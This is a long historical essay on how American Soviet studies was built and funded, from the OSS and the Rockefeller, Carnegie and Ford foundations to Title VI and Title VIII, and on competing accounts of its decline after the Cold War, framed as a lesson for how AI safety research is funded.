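# Soviet and Russian studies after the Cold War, and what their decline suggests about AI safety

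## How Soviet studies was built and who paid for it

Soviet studies was the academic study of the Soviet Union by historians, economists, political scientists, sociologists and literary scholars. It is also called Sovietology, though that term often means only the study of current Soviet politics. The field grew up in the United States after the Second World War as a branch of area studies, in which universities organise research and teaching around a world region and its languages instead of a single discipline. It barely existed at American universities in 1940 but was large by 1965, and private foundations and the federal government paid for much of the growth. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the field became Russian and Eurasian studies, which covers Russia and the other former Soviet states. Scholars disagree about how far it declined after that, and why. Their disagreement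 matters to any field whose funding depends on concern about one danger. AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, may be such a field.

### The few experts of 1945

By the end of the 1930s, about twelve native-born Americans were doing scholarly work on Russia, according to *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975*, a history by Byrnes, a member of the field. This count excludes the Russian émigrés who taught at Harvard, Yale and elsewhere. Berkeley's programme, the largest in the country, produced twenty doctorates across all disciplines between 1920 and 1947. For twenty years after 1936, no American scholar could study in the Soviet Union.

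In September 1941 the federal government employed fewer than twenty people to study the Soviet Union, secretaries included. During the war, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the intelligence agency that preceded the CIA, recruited professors and their graduate students into a Research and Analysis branch. Geroid Robinson, a historian from Columbia University, ran its USSR Division and had forty specialists under him by 1943. He put historians, economists, geographers and anthropologists to work on the same questions, including whether the Soviet Union would survive the German invasion. The division predicted that it would, while most analysts in Washington expected a collapse, according to ASEEES's *On the 50th Anniversary*, Norman Naimark's 1998 presidential address to the field's American association. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to President Kennedy, called the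 branch the "first great center of area studies in the United States", as quoted in SSRC's *Early Cold War Research and the Enduring Relevance Question*.

After the war, the government was again short of experts on the Soviet Union. It employed around two dozen in March 1946, according to the historian David Engerman's *How Philip Mosely helped Soviet Studies moderate American policy*. Two years later, the new CIA had thirty-eight Soviet analysts, only twelve of whom spoke any Russian.

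Engerman told Inside Higher Ed that wartime service left behind a network of scholars, officials and foundation officers who were comfortable using scholarship to serve the nation and who believed, with too much confidence, that their work had helped win the war. They drew their lessons about area training and team research before the phrase "Cold War" came into everyday use in late 1947.

### Columbia and Harvard

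Robinson began to plan a university institute while the United States and the Soviet Union were still allies. In October 1943 he wrote to a Columbia dean, Schuyler Wallace, proposing a graduate programme to train scholar-teachers on Russia in several disciplines. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $250,000, and Columbia's Russian Institute, the first of its kind in the country, admitted its first students in September 1946. It had five professors: Robinson, the economist Abram Bergson, the lawyer John Hazard, the diplomatic historian Philip Mosely and the literary scholar Ernest Simmons. Four had served in the wartime government, and Simmons had run a Russian programme for officials and soldiers at Cornell. Robinson insisted that every student master one discipline as well as the region.

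Byrnes reports that Robinson could easily have raised funds in Washington but chose not to, because he thought the country needed a base outside government for studying the Soviet Union. Columbia paid for the posts, the administration and the library, and Rockefeller paid for fellowships and later for research, travel and publishing.

The institute was independently funded but still close to the state. *To Make World Culture Our Own* (Chen 2020), which draws on the archives of Columbia and the foundations, reports that the men who shaped the institute moved between the foundations, the government and the university. Columbia chose the founding staff as much for their wartime service as for their knowledge of Russia, and it designed the training so that agencies could recruit graduates at once. By Byrnes's count, slightly more than a third of those who finished Russian area programmes in the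 first decade after 1946 entered government service, and about a third became teachers and scholars. After that decade, roughly three-quarters went into academic work.

Harvard's Russian Research Center had its origins in 1947, when Frederick Osborn, a Carnegie Corporation trustee in the American delegation to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, could not make sense of his Soviet counterparts. He turned to John Gardner, a psychologist on Carnegie's staff. *The Rise and Fall of Wartime Social Science* (Engerman, 2011) describes how Gardner, who believed that the "behavioral sciences" (sociology, social psychology and cultural anthropology) could explain Soviet conduct, chose Harvard as the place to try. Carnegie gave $75,000 to start with and promised ten times as much if the experiment worked. The center opened in 1948 under Clyde Kluckhohn, an anthropologist who had studied Japanese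 morale during the war and knew no Russian. None of the four scholars on its founding committee was an expert on Russia, although Harvard had several who were.

Carnegie Corporation of New York wrote in *Carnegie Corporation and Russia* (2005) that it had acted because of a "dangerous gap" between the growing rivalry of the superpowers and how little Americans understood of Soviet behaviour. The government found the new centre useful almost immediately. Before the centre had formally opened, its senior staff met the Director of Central Intelligence. Within two years Kluckhohn was complaining that informal requests from the CIA and other agencies had, in some weeks, stopped the research of more than half his people.

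Official interest in Soviet studies did little to protect its scholars from suspicion. Naimark says Columbia lobbied for institutes at other universities partly to answer the charge that its own was a centre of Soviet infiltration. The Harvard centre's associate director, H. Stuart Hughes, had to resign in 1948 because he backed Henry Wallace, the presidential candidate who favoured cooperation with Moscow.

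### What the grants paid for

The American Council of Learned Societies and the Social Science Research Council sponsored a Joint Committee on Slavic Studies from 1948. Mosely chaired it. Engerman jokingly calls it the field's Politburo. In a lecture reported in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, he said the committee practised central planning and divided teaching, training and research among the universities.

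Much of the committee's work was dull but necessary. Scholars who could not enter the Soviet Union had to rely on its press, so the committee raised money for the *Current Digest of the Soviet Press*, which began publishing translations in 1949. It also supported a scholarly journal and helped libraries build collections. The organisers had to keep American postal inspectors from holding up Soviet newspapers. Joseph Berliner, an economist of the first postwar generation, recalled in Dresen's *Looking Back at the Origins of Soviet Studies* that the Soviet practice of "self-criticism" filled the press with stories of schemes and fiddles at individual factories. The stories never implicated top officials, but they showed how the planned economy ran in practice.

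Fellowships were the most important thing the foundations paid for. Fewer than half of the students who entered the Harvard and Columbia programmes in 1948 had ever studied Russian, so they needed funding for extra years of language and area courses on top of a normal doctorate. Carnegie gave $700,000 over five years for research and travel by young scholars of all foreign areas. The Ford Foundation, which was richer than the others and entered the field in 1951, funded graduate fellowships for 430 people working on Russia and Eastern Europe between 1952 and 1962. From 1951 to 1969, Ford spent $294 million on international studies of all regions, at home and abroad, including $155 million that went to American universities. The Philanthropy Roundtable says that, roughly, Rockefeller and Carnegie set up university centres while Ford supported individuals. Ford turned to institutions around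 1960, when there were enough trained people to staff them.

Exchanges came last, because the Soviet government resisted them. Simmons went to Moscow in 1947 to negotiate one but came back without an agreement. The two governments signed a cultural agreement in 1958, and from then on American graduate students could work in Soviet libraries and archives under a programme that the universities ran jointly. Soviet visitors also came to the United States, and one of the first was Aleksandr Yakovlev, later a leading figure in Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

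The field grew quickly. Byrnes counts 18 colleges and universities teaching Russian in 1939-40, 128 in 1946, 211 in 1953 and 600 in 1965. The number of Russian area programmes rose from 5 in 1951 to 58 in 1971. Universities awarded about 600 doctorates in Russian studies in the 1950s and another 400 in the next five years.

Soviet studies also focused almost entirely on Russia, though the Soviet Union held dozens of nationalities. Michael Karpovich, the Harvard historian who trained more Americans in Russian history than anybody else, supervised eight dissertations on the other nationalities, and only one was published. Scholars neglected these nationalities partly because the languages were hard and the regions closed. Engerman also blames a then-fashionable theory that inherited identities fade as a society modernises.

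### The Refugee Interview Project

The military paid for Harvard's Refugee Interview Project, the largest piece of research in the early field. The project grew out of an earlier contract, under which the Air Force hired survey researchers at the University of Michigan in the late 1940s to study Soviet refugees in occupied Germany. The Air Force wanted them to produce a list of thirty Soviet cities "which ought or ought not to be bombed". The results disappointed the sponsors, who turned to Kluckhohn.

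Two men in the Air Force, Lieutenant Colonel Raymond Sleeper and the sociologist Raymond Bowers, made the Harvard contract possible. Sleeper had studied under Kluckhohn, and Bowers ran the Human Resources Research Institute, the Air Force body that paid for the work. Both wanted real social science. The contract, signed in June 1950 and renewed until January 1954, was for a study of Soviet society that concentrated on its defence capabilities (Brandenberger, 2020, *A Guide to Working with the Harvard Project*). The researchers kept widening the subject and spent more than $900,000, which Engerman equates to almost $9 million in 2009 money.

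Kluckhohn made open publication a condition of taking the contract because Harvard banned classified research and his junior staff needed to publish. He also agreed to a second contract through which relevant material could pass into classified channels. One participant remarked that the arrangement had a great many difficulties.

The sociologist Alex Inkeles and the social psychologist Raymond Bauer did most of the work. Between September 1950 and May 1951, their team collected nearly ten thousand written questionnaires from refugees in West Germany and Austria. They then held 707 long interviews with 331 people, some of which took place later in New York. About half the interviews were life histories covering work, family, schooling and politics. The rest focused on specific subjects such as factory management, medicine, government or life under German occupation. Graduate students did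 much of the interviewing and used the data in their dissertations, so the Air Force was paying to train specialists as well as for a report.

The Air Force's own intelligence staff had other interests and gave Harvard fourteen pages of questions, nearly all on military topics. Bauer had at first called the assessment of Soviet strengths and weaknesses a "relatively minor job", to be done once the scholarship was finished. By August 1951, under pressure from officers, he was begging his staff to show at least some concern for the sponsor's needs. Kluckhohn promised the Air Force a working model of Soviet society that could predict the effects of shocks as severe as the simultaneous atomic bombing of twenty major cities.

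The Harvard team concluded that the Soviet Union was a stable industrial society whose citizens took pride in its power and liked its welfare provision. They judged that Soviet citizens would not greet American invaders as liberators, at a time when some in the Air Force and in Congress were calling for the United States to roll back Soviet power by force. The refugees themselves expressed "intense hatred" for the people in power and resented the police terror and the collective farms, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scholars' Examination of the Soviet System*, which summarised the team's 1956 book. The team called it a "pessimistic finding" that the government could win much more solid support by supplying more consumer goods and easing the terror.

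The sample was skewed, as Kluckhohn warned his sponsors. It included too many people from the western regions that Germany had overrun and too many who had chosen not to go home. Brandenberger told Faber and Moon (2021), in *Harvard's Peek Behind the Iron Curtain*, that many were also waiting for papers to emigrate to the United States or Canada and had good reason to sound anti-communist. Yet the same people answered like social democrats when asked about health care or education. The skewed sample and the incentive to sound anti-communist should both have made the Soviet system look weaker than it was, which strengthens the finding that it had real support. The project's main weakness was that it treated the Communist Party mostly as a social institution and gave too little attention to politics and repression. Engerman thinks this habit misled students of Soviet politics for years afterwards.

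Congress disliked the project for its own reasons. Senator Homer Ferguson could not understand why the Air Force had paid for a study of the Soviet social system rather than of targets. The Harvard Crimson's *Research Center Studies Soviet Social System* (1953) reported that other senators doubted Harvard's faculty could be trusted with research on Russia at all. President Eisenhower's national security adviser thought the complaints absurd, and the project survived. But after the summer of 1953 the Air Force dissolved Bowers's institute, which had sponsored it, and dismissed him. The Harvard centre gradually became a base for individual scholars working on their own books. The Air Force had lost interest in broad social research on the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War because its idea of useful knowledge had narrowed. Nobody repeated the study for a generation. A State Department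 memorandum, *Support for III Soviet Emigration Project* (Spiers, 1981), reported that after some ten years of effort the government had approved a five-year study of newer émigrés to update Harvard's.

The project also bears on a dispute about who built the field. Byrnes holds that government played no role in the postwar surge of interest and that, until 1957, it did little beyond improving the Library of Congress and offering jobs. His account fits Columbia but fits Harvard poorly, because the Air Force contract there was larger than everything Carnegie had promised in 1947.

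### Title VI, the National Council and Title VIII

Regular federal support followed the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. Eleven months later Congress passed the *National Defense Education Act* (Public Law 85-864, 1958). Section 101 declared that the nation's security required the fullest development of its young people's skills, and that "the present emergency" demanded more opportunities for education. The act's stated purpose was to supply trained manpower for national defence, but the next section barred federal officials from any control over what universities taught.

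Title VI of the Act dealt with languages and world regions, and the Department of Education runs it today. Its two oldest programs are still the main ones for area studies. The first awards competitive grants to universities to run a centre on one region, with language teaching, courses and library holdings. The government set up nineteen such centres in 1959, according to the National Foreign Language Center's *Language and area centers established*, and their successors are called National Resource Centers. The second program is Foreign Language and Area Studies (FLAS) fellowships, which universities award to students learning a language and studying the region where it is spoken.

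The National Academies' *Legislative History* records that Congress conceived Title VI as a temporary emergency measure. Congress then extended it several times and folded it into the general law on higher education. The programme covered the whole world from the beginning, and Engerman finds it ironic that a contest with one enemy persuaded Americans to study everybody. Soviet specialists therefore shared the programme with scholars of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

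The easy partnership between campus and government broke down in the 1960s. The exposure of Project Camelot, an Army-sponsored social science study, and then the Vietnam War made younger scholars wary of government money, while the agencies wanted work they could apply directly. By the late 1970s, with foundation grants and student numbers falling, some Soviet specialists went back to the Pentagon, and eventually to the CIA, with a plan meant to satisfy both scholars and the agencies. The result was the National Council for Soviet and East European Research, founded in 1978. The government funded it, but scholars alone chose the projects, on academic merit, and each grant holder wrote a report that went to the agencies.

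Title VIII put such support into law. A forerunner of 1982, U.S. Congress' *Soviet-Bloc Research and Training Act of 1982* (1982), did not pass under that name. In November 1983 Congress enacted a revised version as the eighth title of a larger public law, from which the programme takes its name. The State Department administers it, and it pays for research and language training on the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe only. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Soviet-Eastern European Research and Training Act of 1983* (1983), promised to secure the nation's "independent factual knowledge" of the region and to keep up the capacity for advanced research on which that knowledge depends. Its findings put national security first, ahead of foreign relations and the management of domestic affairs. PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §4501* summarises the five activities that the law supports:

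- graduate training;
- advanced research;
- making research public;
- contact between government and private specialists;
- first-hand experience of the countries concerned.

All of it was to be unclassified and to have stable, long-term funding. The money reached scholars through national organisations such as the Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington.

### An enemy and a civilisation

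The founders gave two reasons for building the field. The first was that the United States faced a powerful adversary and needed to understand it. Henry Roberts, who became the Russian Institute's director in 1956, said that its "primary object" was to perform a national service, and Kluckhohn told Gardner that nothing was more urgent for scholarship or for the national interest. The second reason was that Russia deserved study as one of the world's civilisations, whoever governed it and whether or not it was a threat. Engerman finds this reason in the founders' own case for the field, and the training they set up supports his reading, because students of Soviet politics also studied Russian history and literature. Robinson's 1943 plea doesn't quite fit either reason. He argued from a coming shift in "the distribution of world power", which made the Soviet Union important without making it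 an enemy.

Few of the founders felt they had to choose between studying Russia for its culture and studying it because of the Soviet threat. Their patrons varied more in which reason they acted on. In a 1954 internal paper at Rockefeller, Charles Fahs made a purely civilisational argument, urging Americans to treat the whole of human culture as their heritage. Carnegie acted on the threat, moving its money to domestic causes in the mid-1960s and funding work on the Soviet Union again in 1983 through a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War. Congress cited defence in the National Defense Education Act of 1958 and national security in the Soviet-Eastern European Research and Training Act of 1983.

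The same budget could serve both reasons for studying the Soviet Union because the country was closed. James Millar, in *The Future of Slavic Area Studies*, points out that an economist could study France from published statistics, while the Soviet Union hid or falsified its figures and silenced its own scholars. An American who wanted to understand its economy or politics had to learn the language and culture first, much as an anthropologist would. Departments of history, language and literature provided that training and grew along with the social sciences. In Millar's judgement, governments gave the money primarily for security, but while the country stayed closed, even officials who cared only about security had to pay for Russian teaching.

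## The view that the field declined because its enemy disappeared

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States lost its main adversary. According to the familiar account of the decline of Soviet studies, Americans had funded the field because they feared the Soviet Union, and they lost their reason to fund it when that fear went away. Scott Palmer, a historian at the University of Texas at Arlington, told Public Seminar in 2024 that the field "emerged as a product of federal funding during Cold War". He attributed its later decline mainly to a shift of federal money and university programmes from Russia to other places, including Ukraine, Central Asia and the Baltic states.

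### The case as its holders make it

The best-known statements of this view date from 2013 to 2015. In the autumn of 2013 the State Department stopped funding Title VIII, and a few months later Russia annexed Crimea. The political scientist Charles King connected the two events in *The Decline of International Studies* (Foreign Affairs, 2015). He argues that American power rested on knowledge of other countries as well as on money and arms, and that the Cold War had produced much of that knowledge. He dates the universities' serious interest in Russia to the start of the Cold War and Washington's to Sputnik. Ending Title VIII saved $3.3 million, which King compares to the price of two cruise missiles.

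King thinks the loss of the enemy was only one cause of the decline. He also thinks political scientists drifted away from "knowing real things about real places", foundation boards came to want quick and measurable results, and members of Congress found professors a convenient target. He denies that funders simply moved their money from Russia to newer dangers. The Carnegie Corporation ended its fellowships on Muslim societies in 2009, while American troops were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, when a foundation that followed danger closely would be expected to keep them.

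Kenneth Yalowitz, a former ambassador to Belarus and Georgia, and Matthew Rojansky, then director of the Kennan Institute, put more weight on money and jobs. *The Slow Death of Russian and Eurasian Studies* (The National Interest, 2014) argues that young people were still interested in Russia but could not find posts or fellowships. The Ford Foundation had closed its operations in Russia in 2009 and the MacArthur Foundation had halved its grants from 2011, partly because the Russian government was harassing organisations that took foreign money. Yalowitz and Rojansky consider the cuts in federal funding by far the worst, because they fell directly on the institutions that taught and did research. They accept that there were valid arguments for shifting resources to Asia or the Middle East, and report that students saw better careers there.

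Yalowitz and Rojansky place most of the damage to the field after 2010, about twenty years after the Soviet Union collapsed. This timing fits poorly with the familiar view that the field declined because its enemy disappeared.

Laura Adams, a sociologist at Harvard's Davis Center for Russian and Eurasian Studies, comes closest to showing that officials tied the funding to the Cold War. In *The Crisis of US Funding for Area Studies*, Adams (2013) describes a growing feeling in Washington that universities should pay for area studies themselves, and that post-Soviet studies was "obsolete". She writes that legislators saw Title VIII as a programme with "a post-Cold War expiration date". At a conference in 2012, she asked Robert Blake, the Assistant Secretary of State for South and Central Asian Affairs, what scholars should do about cuts to the programmes that had trained his own staff. He replied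 that the money was not coming back and that partnerships with private business might be the answer. Adams doubted that Exxon Mobil would pay for Americans to learn Turkmen. She had a stake in the funding and was reporting a general impression, and she names no legislator who held the view. Blake's answer, as she reports it, did not mention the Cold War.

### From danger to posts

The account describes a chain of causes that starts with what may be called the danger rationale, the argument that a field deserves money because it helps against one particular danger. A legislator can justify spending on Uzbek lessons by pointing to the Soviet threat, and a foundation officer can make the same case to a board.

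The money then pays for fellowships, fieldwork and posts. Stephen Hanson, a political scientist who had held Title VIII grants, said that "a remarkable percentage" of working specialists had received them at some point (The Moscow Times, *Key Russia Program Axed Amid U.S. Government Cuts*).

Funding can influence what students choose to study. Adams told a reporter that she chose Uzbekistan, a country her sociology department "had never heard of", largely because she knew Title VIII would pay for it (Schreck (2013), *US Defunds Venerable Russian Studies Program*). Samuel Charap, a Russia specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, said in PONARS Eurasia's *Why Washington Must Try Harder to Understand the Kremlin* that graduate students always knew the programme was there to fund their research. Students in turn help to preserve teaching posts, because universities are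 slow to replace a professor whose classes are half empty.

Once the danger passes, each link weakens. The field can then decline simply because nobody fights for it, even if nobody has decided that it is worthless. Adams shows how this happened to Title VIII. The programme had no line of its own in the State Department's budget, so somebody had to secure the money every year. For years Robert Huber, who ran the scholars' National Council, did this with David Obey, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee. Huber died in 2011 and Obey retired. The appropriations act for 2012 provided that the department "may" fund the programme, although the advocates had wanted "shall". By then nobody inside the department was championing Title VIII.

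This helps explain the timing of the cuts. Even if the end of the Cold War did not cause any particular cut, it could have left the field without defenders, so that general spending cuts twenty years later did it unusual harm. But this explanation can fit almost any later cut, whatever its cause. It can be tested only by comparing Russian studies with fields that faced the same spending cuts but had not lost an enemy.

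### The Harriman Institute in the 1990s

*The Cold War, Post-Cold War, and the Academy* (Cooley and Gavrilis 2018) draws on interviews with twenty-six directors, professors, staff and alumni of Columbia's Harriman Institute, which was called the Russian Institute until 1982. Cooley and Gavrilis write that Soviet studies lost both its reason for existing and its "protected status" inside and outside the university. Their account of the institute's losses is more credible because they reject the idea that the field as a whole collapsed.

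By the middle of the 1990s Columbia had stopped replacing professors who retired or left. The Ford Foundation and the Social Science Research Council, which had supported the institute for decades, gave it less. Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs was becoming a professional school organised around subjects such as security and finance. It steered students interested in Russia towards those subjects and away from interdisciplinary training on the region, and area specialists had less and less say in its decisions.

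The university also pressed the institute to find a role in the private sector. Richard Ericson, an economist who directed the institute from 1992 to 1995, recalled that it moved cautiously. Some people proposed making it friendlier to business, but the faculty did not support the plans and no corporate sponsors came forward. The institute did not find a new role in government work either. The US government was paying for advice on Russia's economic reforms throughout these years, but much of the advice came through the Harvard Institute for International Development, from academics who did not specialize in the region.

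The timing of these losses and the withdrawal of the foundations fit the familiar account better than the professional school's change of direction does. A school that prefers finance to regional training has a reason to neglect specialists on Latin America or Africa too, whether or not anyone fears those regions.

### Institutes that closed

Some research bodies went further and closed. The clearest case is the Schweizerisches Ost-Institut, a private institute in Switzerland. Its founder, Peter Sager, began collecting documents on Soviet communism in 1948, as a 23-year-old student, after the communist takeover in Prague. His collection became a library, and in 1959 he added the institute to inform the public about the Soviet threat and propose ways of resisting it. At its height the institute employed up to thirty people, more than any other Swiss body in the field, and its magazine had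 nearly 17,000 subscribers in the early 1960s.

Sager himself raised the possibility of closing the institute in 1989, as its purpose fell away. It was losing subscribers and members of its fundraising association. He tried to widen its mission to democracy in general, but the successor foundation closed at the end of 1994, according to von Werdt, in *Die Schweizerische Osteuropabibliothek und die Osteuropaforschung in der Schweiz*. In November 1993 the Swiss government, the library's largest funder, ordered it to join a university library by the end of 1996 or lose its grant, and in January 1997 it became a branch of the city and university library in Bern. The government had already discussed such a merger in 1971, so the end of the Cold War cannot be the only reason for it. Still, the institute, which existed to warn people about the Soviet Union, closed, while the library, which had the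 same founder and subject but held 150,000 books, survived. Von Werdt, who worked at the library, complained that budget-cutters treated the whole subject as a product of the Cold War that was bound to end with it.

The main American example is the research arm of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, the government-funded stations that broadcast from Munich to Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Its archive of more than 15 million items included the largest known collection of samizdat, the uncensored writing that people in the Soviet bloc passed from hand to hand. RFE/RL's *Our History* acknowledges that when communism fell, some people thought the stations had fulfilled their mission and could be disbanded. GAO's *International Broadcasting* (1995), a review by Congress's audit office, traces the executive branch's doubts about the stations to the end of the Cold War. An April 1994 law required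 the stations to shrink and called for private donors to take over the cost.

The stations survived and moved to Prague, but the research institute closed at the end of 1994 to meet cuts that Congress had ordered. The Moscow Times' *Soros Takes Radio Archives* reported that the financier George Soros's foundation would lease the archive for fifty years and spend at least $15 million over four years on a new body to look after it. That body was the Open Media Research Institute in Prague, which Open Society Archives' *Records of the Open Media Research Institute* lists as the research institute's successor. The American government had stopped paying for the work because the Cold War was over, and a private donor with other reasons for caring about the region paid for part of it instead.

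Germany offers weaker evidence, because its main institute in the field closed nine years after the Soviet collapse and a government may merge two institutes for many reasons. The Federal Institute for East European and International Studies in Cologne, whose predecessor had been founded to study Marxism-Leninism, advised several ministries and brought political scientists, economists and lawyers together to compare what they knew. *The Hub of East European Studies* (Brahm 2005) describes this link between scholars and government as new in Germany. The institute closed in 2000, and a library record, KrimDok's *Bundesinstitut für Ostwissenschaftliche und Internationale Studien*, lists the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a general foreign-policy institute, as its successor.

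In 1992 Peter Kuhbier, vice president of the Free University of Berlin, observed that the Soviet dominance which had held Eastern Europe together as a subject was over. His remark started a public debate on whether the university needed a separate Institute for East European Studies. Staff and students protested, and the university reorganised the institute instead of closing it, according to the institute's *The OEI Lives On*. Germany's science council, the Wissenschaftsrat, objected for a reason unrelated to the Cold War, because it thought research and teaching should follow the disciplines and not be organised mainly by region.

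### Students of Russian

Students left faster than anybody else. American colleges had more than 44,000 students of Russian in 1990 and just under 25,000 in 1995. At Dartmouth College, the number of students starting the language fell from 70 to 15. In Russian Life's *The Decline of Russian* (2001), Jerzy Kolodziej, who ran Indiana University's summer language workshop, gave the familiar explanation that an unknown power holds people's attention most when it "can hurt you".

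The same article gives good reasons to doubt that students chose Russian for its job prospects. Kolodziej said that funding had held up, so there was more money for each student who remained. Benjamin Rifkin, who directed the Russian programme at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, said that jobs had increased after enrolments fell, and that half the government posts requiring Russian were funded but empty. If students had been responding to job prospects, the vacancies should have brought them back. It seems more likely that public attention had drawn them to Russian directly and that they left when it moved elsewhere.

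Attention to the Soviet Union also did not rise and fall exactly with fear of it. By the magazine's own account, American fear peaked in the early and middle 1980s, yet enrolment peaked in 1990, when Gorbachev's reforms were in the news every day. Rifkin called the late 1980s a "blip" and pointed out that enrolment around 2000 was close to its level in the late 1970s. On his reading, much of the apparent collapse was the end of an unusual boom.

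The National Foreign Language Center, a research body in Washington, was more pessimistic at the time. Its report *Russian in the United States* (1995) distinguished the low demand for Russian speakers from the country's long-term need for them, which its researchers thought was considerable. They could not measure that need and recommended a national database to track it. They were more definite about how falling enrolments damage the field. Graduate students in Russian support themselves partly by teaching undergraduates, so when fewer beginners enrol, doctoral programmes lose the means to pay future teachers. Richard Brecht, who wrote the report, told the Chronicle of Higher Education that the field was "eating its young" (quoted in Pollard, *Report on Russian language enrollments*, 1995).

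The center's researchers wrote that the public would not accept large spending on Russian "unless something drastic happens in that area of the world". Enrolments had fallen before and then recovered, but the researchers thought that waiting for another upswing "may be futile" because Russia's status had changed and federal money would probably be lost. Most of their proposals were therefore ways to manage with less. Universities would move resources from beginners' classes to advanced ones, a national centre would distribute teaching materials electronically, and temporary subsidies would keep the most important programmes alive through the bad years. They also wanted an alert network so that scholars could testify when an administrator threatened to close a programme.

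### What officials said in 2013

The State Department invited applications for Title VIII grants for 2013, then cancelled the competition. An official told Schreck, "In this fiscal climate, it just didn't make it," and compared the decision to the department's limits on diplomats' travel. A spokesman told The Moscow Times that the department could not fund all its programmes while Congress was forcing spending down. Neither suggested that Russia no longer mattered. In December, scholarly associations, university presidents and retired ambassadors wrote to Secretary of State John Kerry in a letter published by ASEEES (2013), the field's American association. They also argued about cost, saying that $3.5 million a year was cheap for what the programme gave to diplomacy.

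Officials seldom announce that a subject has become unimportant, so their silence does not prove they still valued it. When a department is short of money, what it chooses to fund shows its priorities. Mark Galeotti, an expert on Russia's security services, saw in this department a "cult of 'fungibility'", the belief that clever people can be retrained for whatever comes up, "Syria today, China tomorrow". An official who believes that will pay for expertise on the current danger and see little point in maintaining expertise on a past one.

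Park's *Title VIII Funding Returns* announced that Title VIII was back for the 2014 fiscal year with less than half its 2012 budget. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, remarked that the department had remembered the programme only when the crisis in Ukraine broke out. King instead credits lobbying by universities and scholarly associations. Both may be right, since the crisis gave the lobbyists a much better argument than they had in December.

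### What the account predicts

If the field declined because its enemy disappeared, the decline should have been sharp and begun soon after 1991. Student numbers and foundation funding should have fallen before academic posts, because students can leave within a year and foundations can leave when a grant runs out, while tenured professors stay until retirement. A decline that was well under way by the 1970s would count against this explanation. A sharp fall soon after 1991 would not prove it, however, because the Soviet collapse damaged the field's reputation at the same time as it removed the fear of an enemy. Almost no American Sovietologist had predicted the collapse, and Andrew Kuchins, who ran the Russia programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, recalled in the PONARS Eurasia article that it dealt the discipline a powerful blow.

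If the field declined because its enemy disappeared, it should also have declined more than the study of other regions. Every kind of area studies suffered from tight budgets and from departments that had little use for regional knowledge, and the Title VI cuts of 2011 hit centres for all parts of the world, so the missing enemy can explain only the extra loss in Russian studies. Adams's figures show some extra loss, with federal funding for the Russian and Eurasian centres falling further after 2007 than funding for international education as a whole.

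Finally, this view predicts that the field will recover when Russia is feared again. This is the most useful prediction for testing the view, because the other suspected causes would not reverse when Russia invades a neighbour. Yalowitz and Rojansky expected Russia to demand far more attention after Crimea, and The Moscow Times' *After Crimea, West's Spies, Armies to Raise Russia Focus* (2014) reported that Western governments, whose expertise had "diminished drastically" since the fall of the Berlin Wall, were about to turn back to Russia. In May 2015 the German government told parliament that knowledge of contemporary Russia and its neighbours had declined since the end of the Cold War, with serious gaps in sociology, economics and political science, and that the crisis in Ukraine had made it urgent to fill them. Germany had closed its institute in Cologne fifteen years earlier, and Deutscher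 Bundestag's *Planungen der Bundesregierung für ein neues Russland- und Osteuropa-Institut* (2015) sets out the plan for a new one in Berlin, with fifteen researchers and €5.5 million up to 2017.

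## The view that the field was declining before 1991

In *Know Your Enemy* (2009), a history of America's Soviet experts, David Engerman argues that Soviet studies began to decline well before the Soviet Union dissolved. Most of the changes he blames date from the 1950s and 1960s, when Americans had good reason to fear the Soviet Union as a nuclear rival. Some of these changes took place in Washington, but he also blames the universities. He told Inside Higher Ed that scholars should notice that "one of the enemies of area studies was us" before they accuse the government.

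### What the agencies counted as relevant

In the early 1950s, officials who paid for research on the Soviet Union were often willing to let scholars pursue their own academic interests. Engerman's main example is Harvard's refugee interviews. Another is research on the Soviet economy at the RAND Corporation, which the Air Force had founded. The CIA based its methods of estimating Soviet output on RAND's research, but President Eisenhower distrusted the estimates because he could not believe that central planning might outperform a market.

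According to Engerman, the agencies narrowed their idea of "relevance" in the 1960s, as the Air Force had already done when it lost interest in the Harvard project. He attributes the decline of large team projects in the 1950s mainly to this narrowing. Fear of an enemy was evidently not enough to keep sponsors paying scholars to study it.

But the field as a whole kept growing. From 1958, Title VI funded centres and language teaching without requiring results that an agency could use. Engerman, in the ChinaTalk podcast interview *Lessons from Cold War Sovietology + DC Meetup*, credits this money with building up area studies at Berkeley, Wisconsin, Indiana and Michigan. The number of university students taking Russian doubled between 1958 and 1962, and there were more Russian area programmes in 1971 than ever before. Team contract research declined first, and teaching did not decline for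 another decade or so.

### Scholars and the government after 1968

The founders of the field saw nothing wrong with advising a dissertation one day and consulting for the CIA the next. Engerman calls this a "remarkable innocence", though some of the Sovietologists he interviewed would disagree. In the 1960s younger scholars, who had not served in the Second World War, learned how much university research the government secretly sponsored. Their elders could not understand their complaint that the money must have affected the work. By Engerman's account, close work between universities and the government caused little controversy from 1940 to 1968 but has been controversial ever since.

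The quarrel was bitter inside the institutes. Cooley and Gavrilis's interviewees remembered violent incidents and nervous breakdowns at Columbia in 1968. Andrew Cordier, who ran the School of International Affairs, was ridiculed when he asked whether people were there "to get an education or make a revolution". Edward Kasinec recalled that students took on their professors' political reputations, and that some regarded the émigrés on campus as devious and avoided them.

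It is harder to show that the loss of trust cost the field much money. Columbia's leading professors, including Zbigniew Brzezinski and Marshall Shulman, still had close connections in government, business and the press, and Columbia's institute became more prominent nationally under Shulman. In 1978 the National Council gave scholars and the agencies a new way to work together. Individual scholars kept advising officials throughout, but after 1968 nobody could assume that a whole institute would.

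### The shortages of the 1970s

The foundations did more damage. Around 1967 the Ford Foundation turned away from international studies at American universities. It began building up universities abroad, and at home it funded urban studies and African-American studies, which Engerman calls a belated response to the uprisings of the decade. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian who later worked in the Reagan White House, joked about the change in a toast. He imagined Ford's president explaining that the foundation supported black studies, urban studies and even "studies in scarlet", but that Russian studies was "a bit passé".

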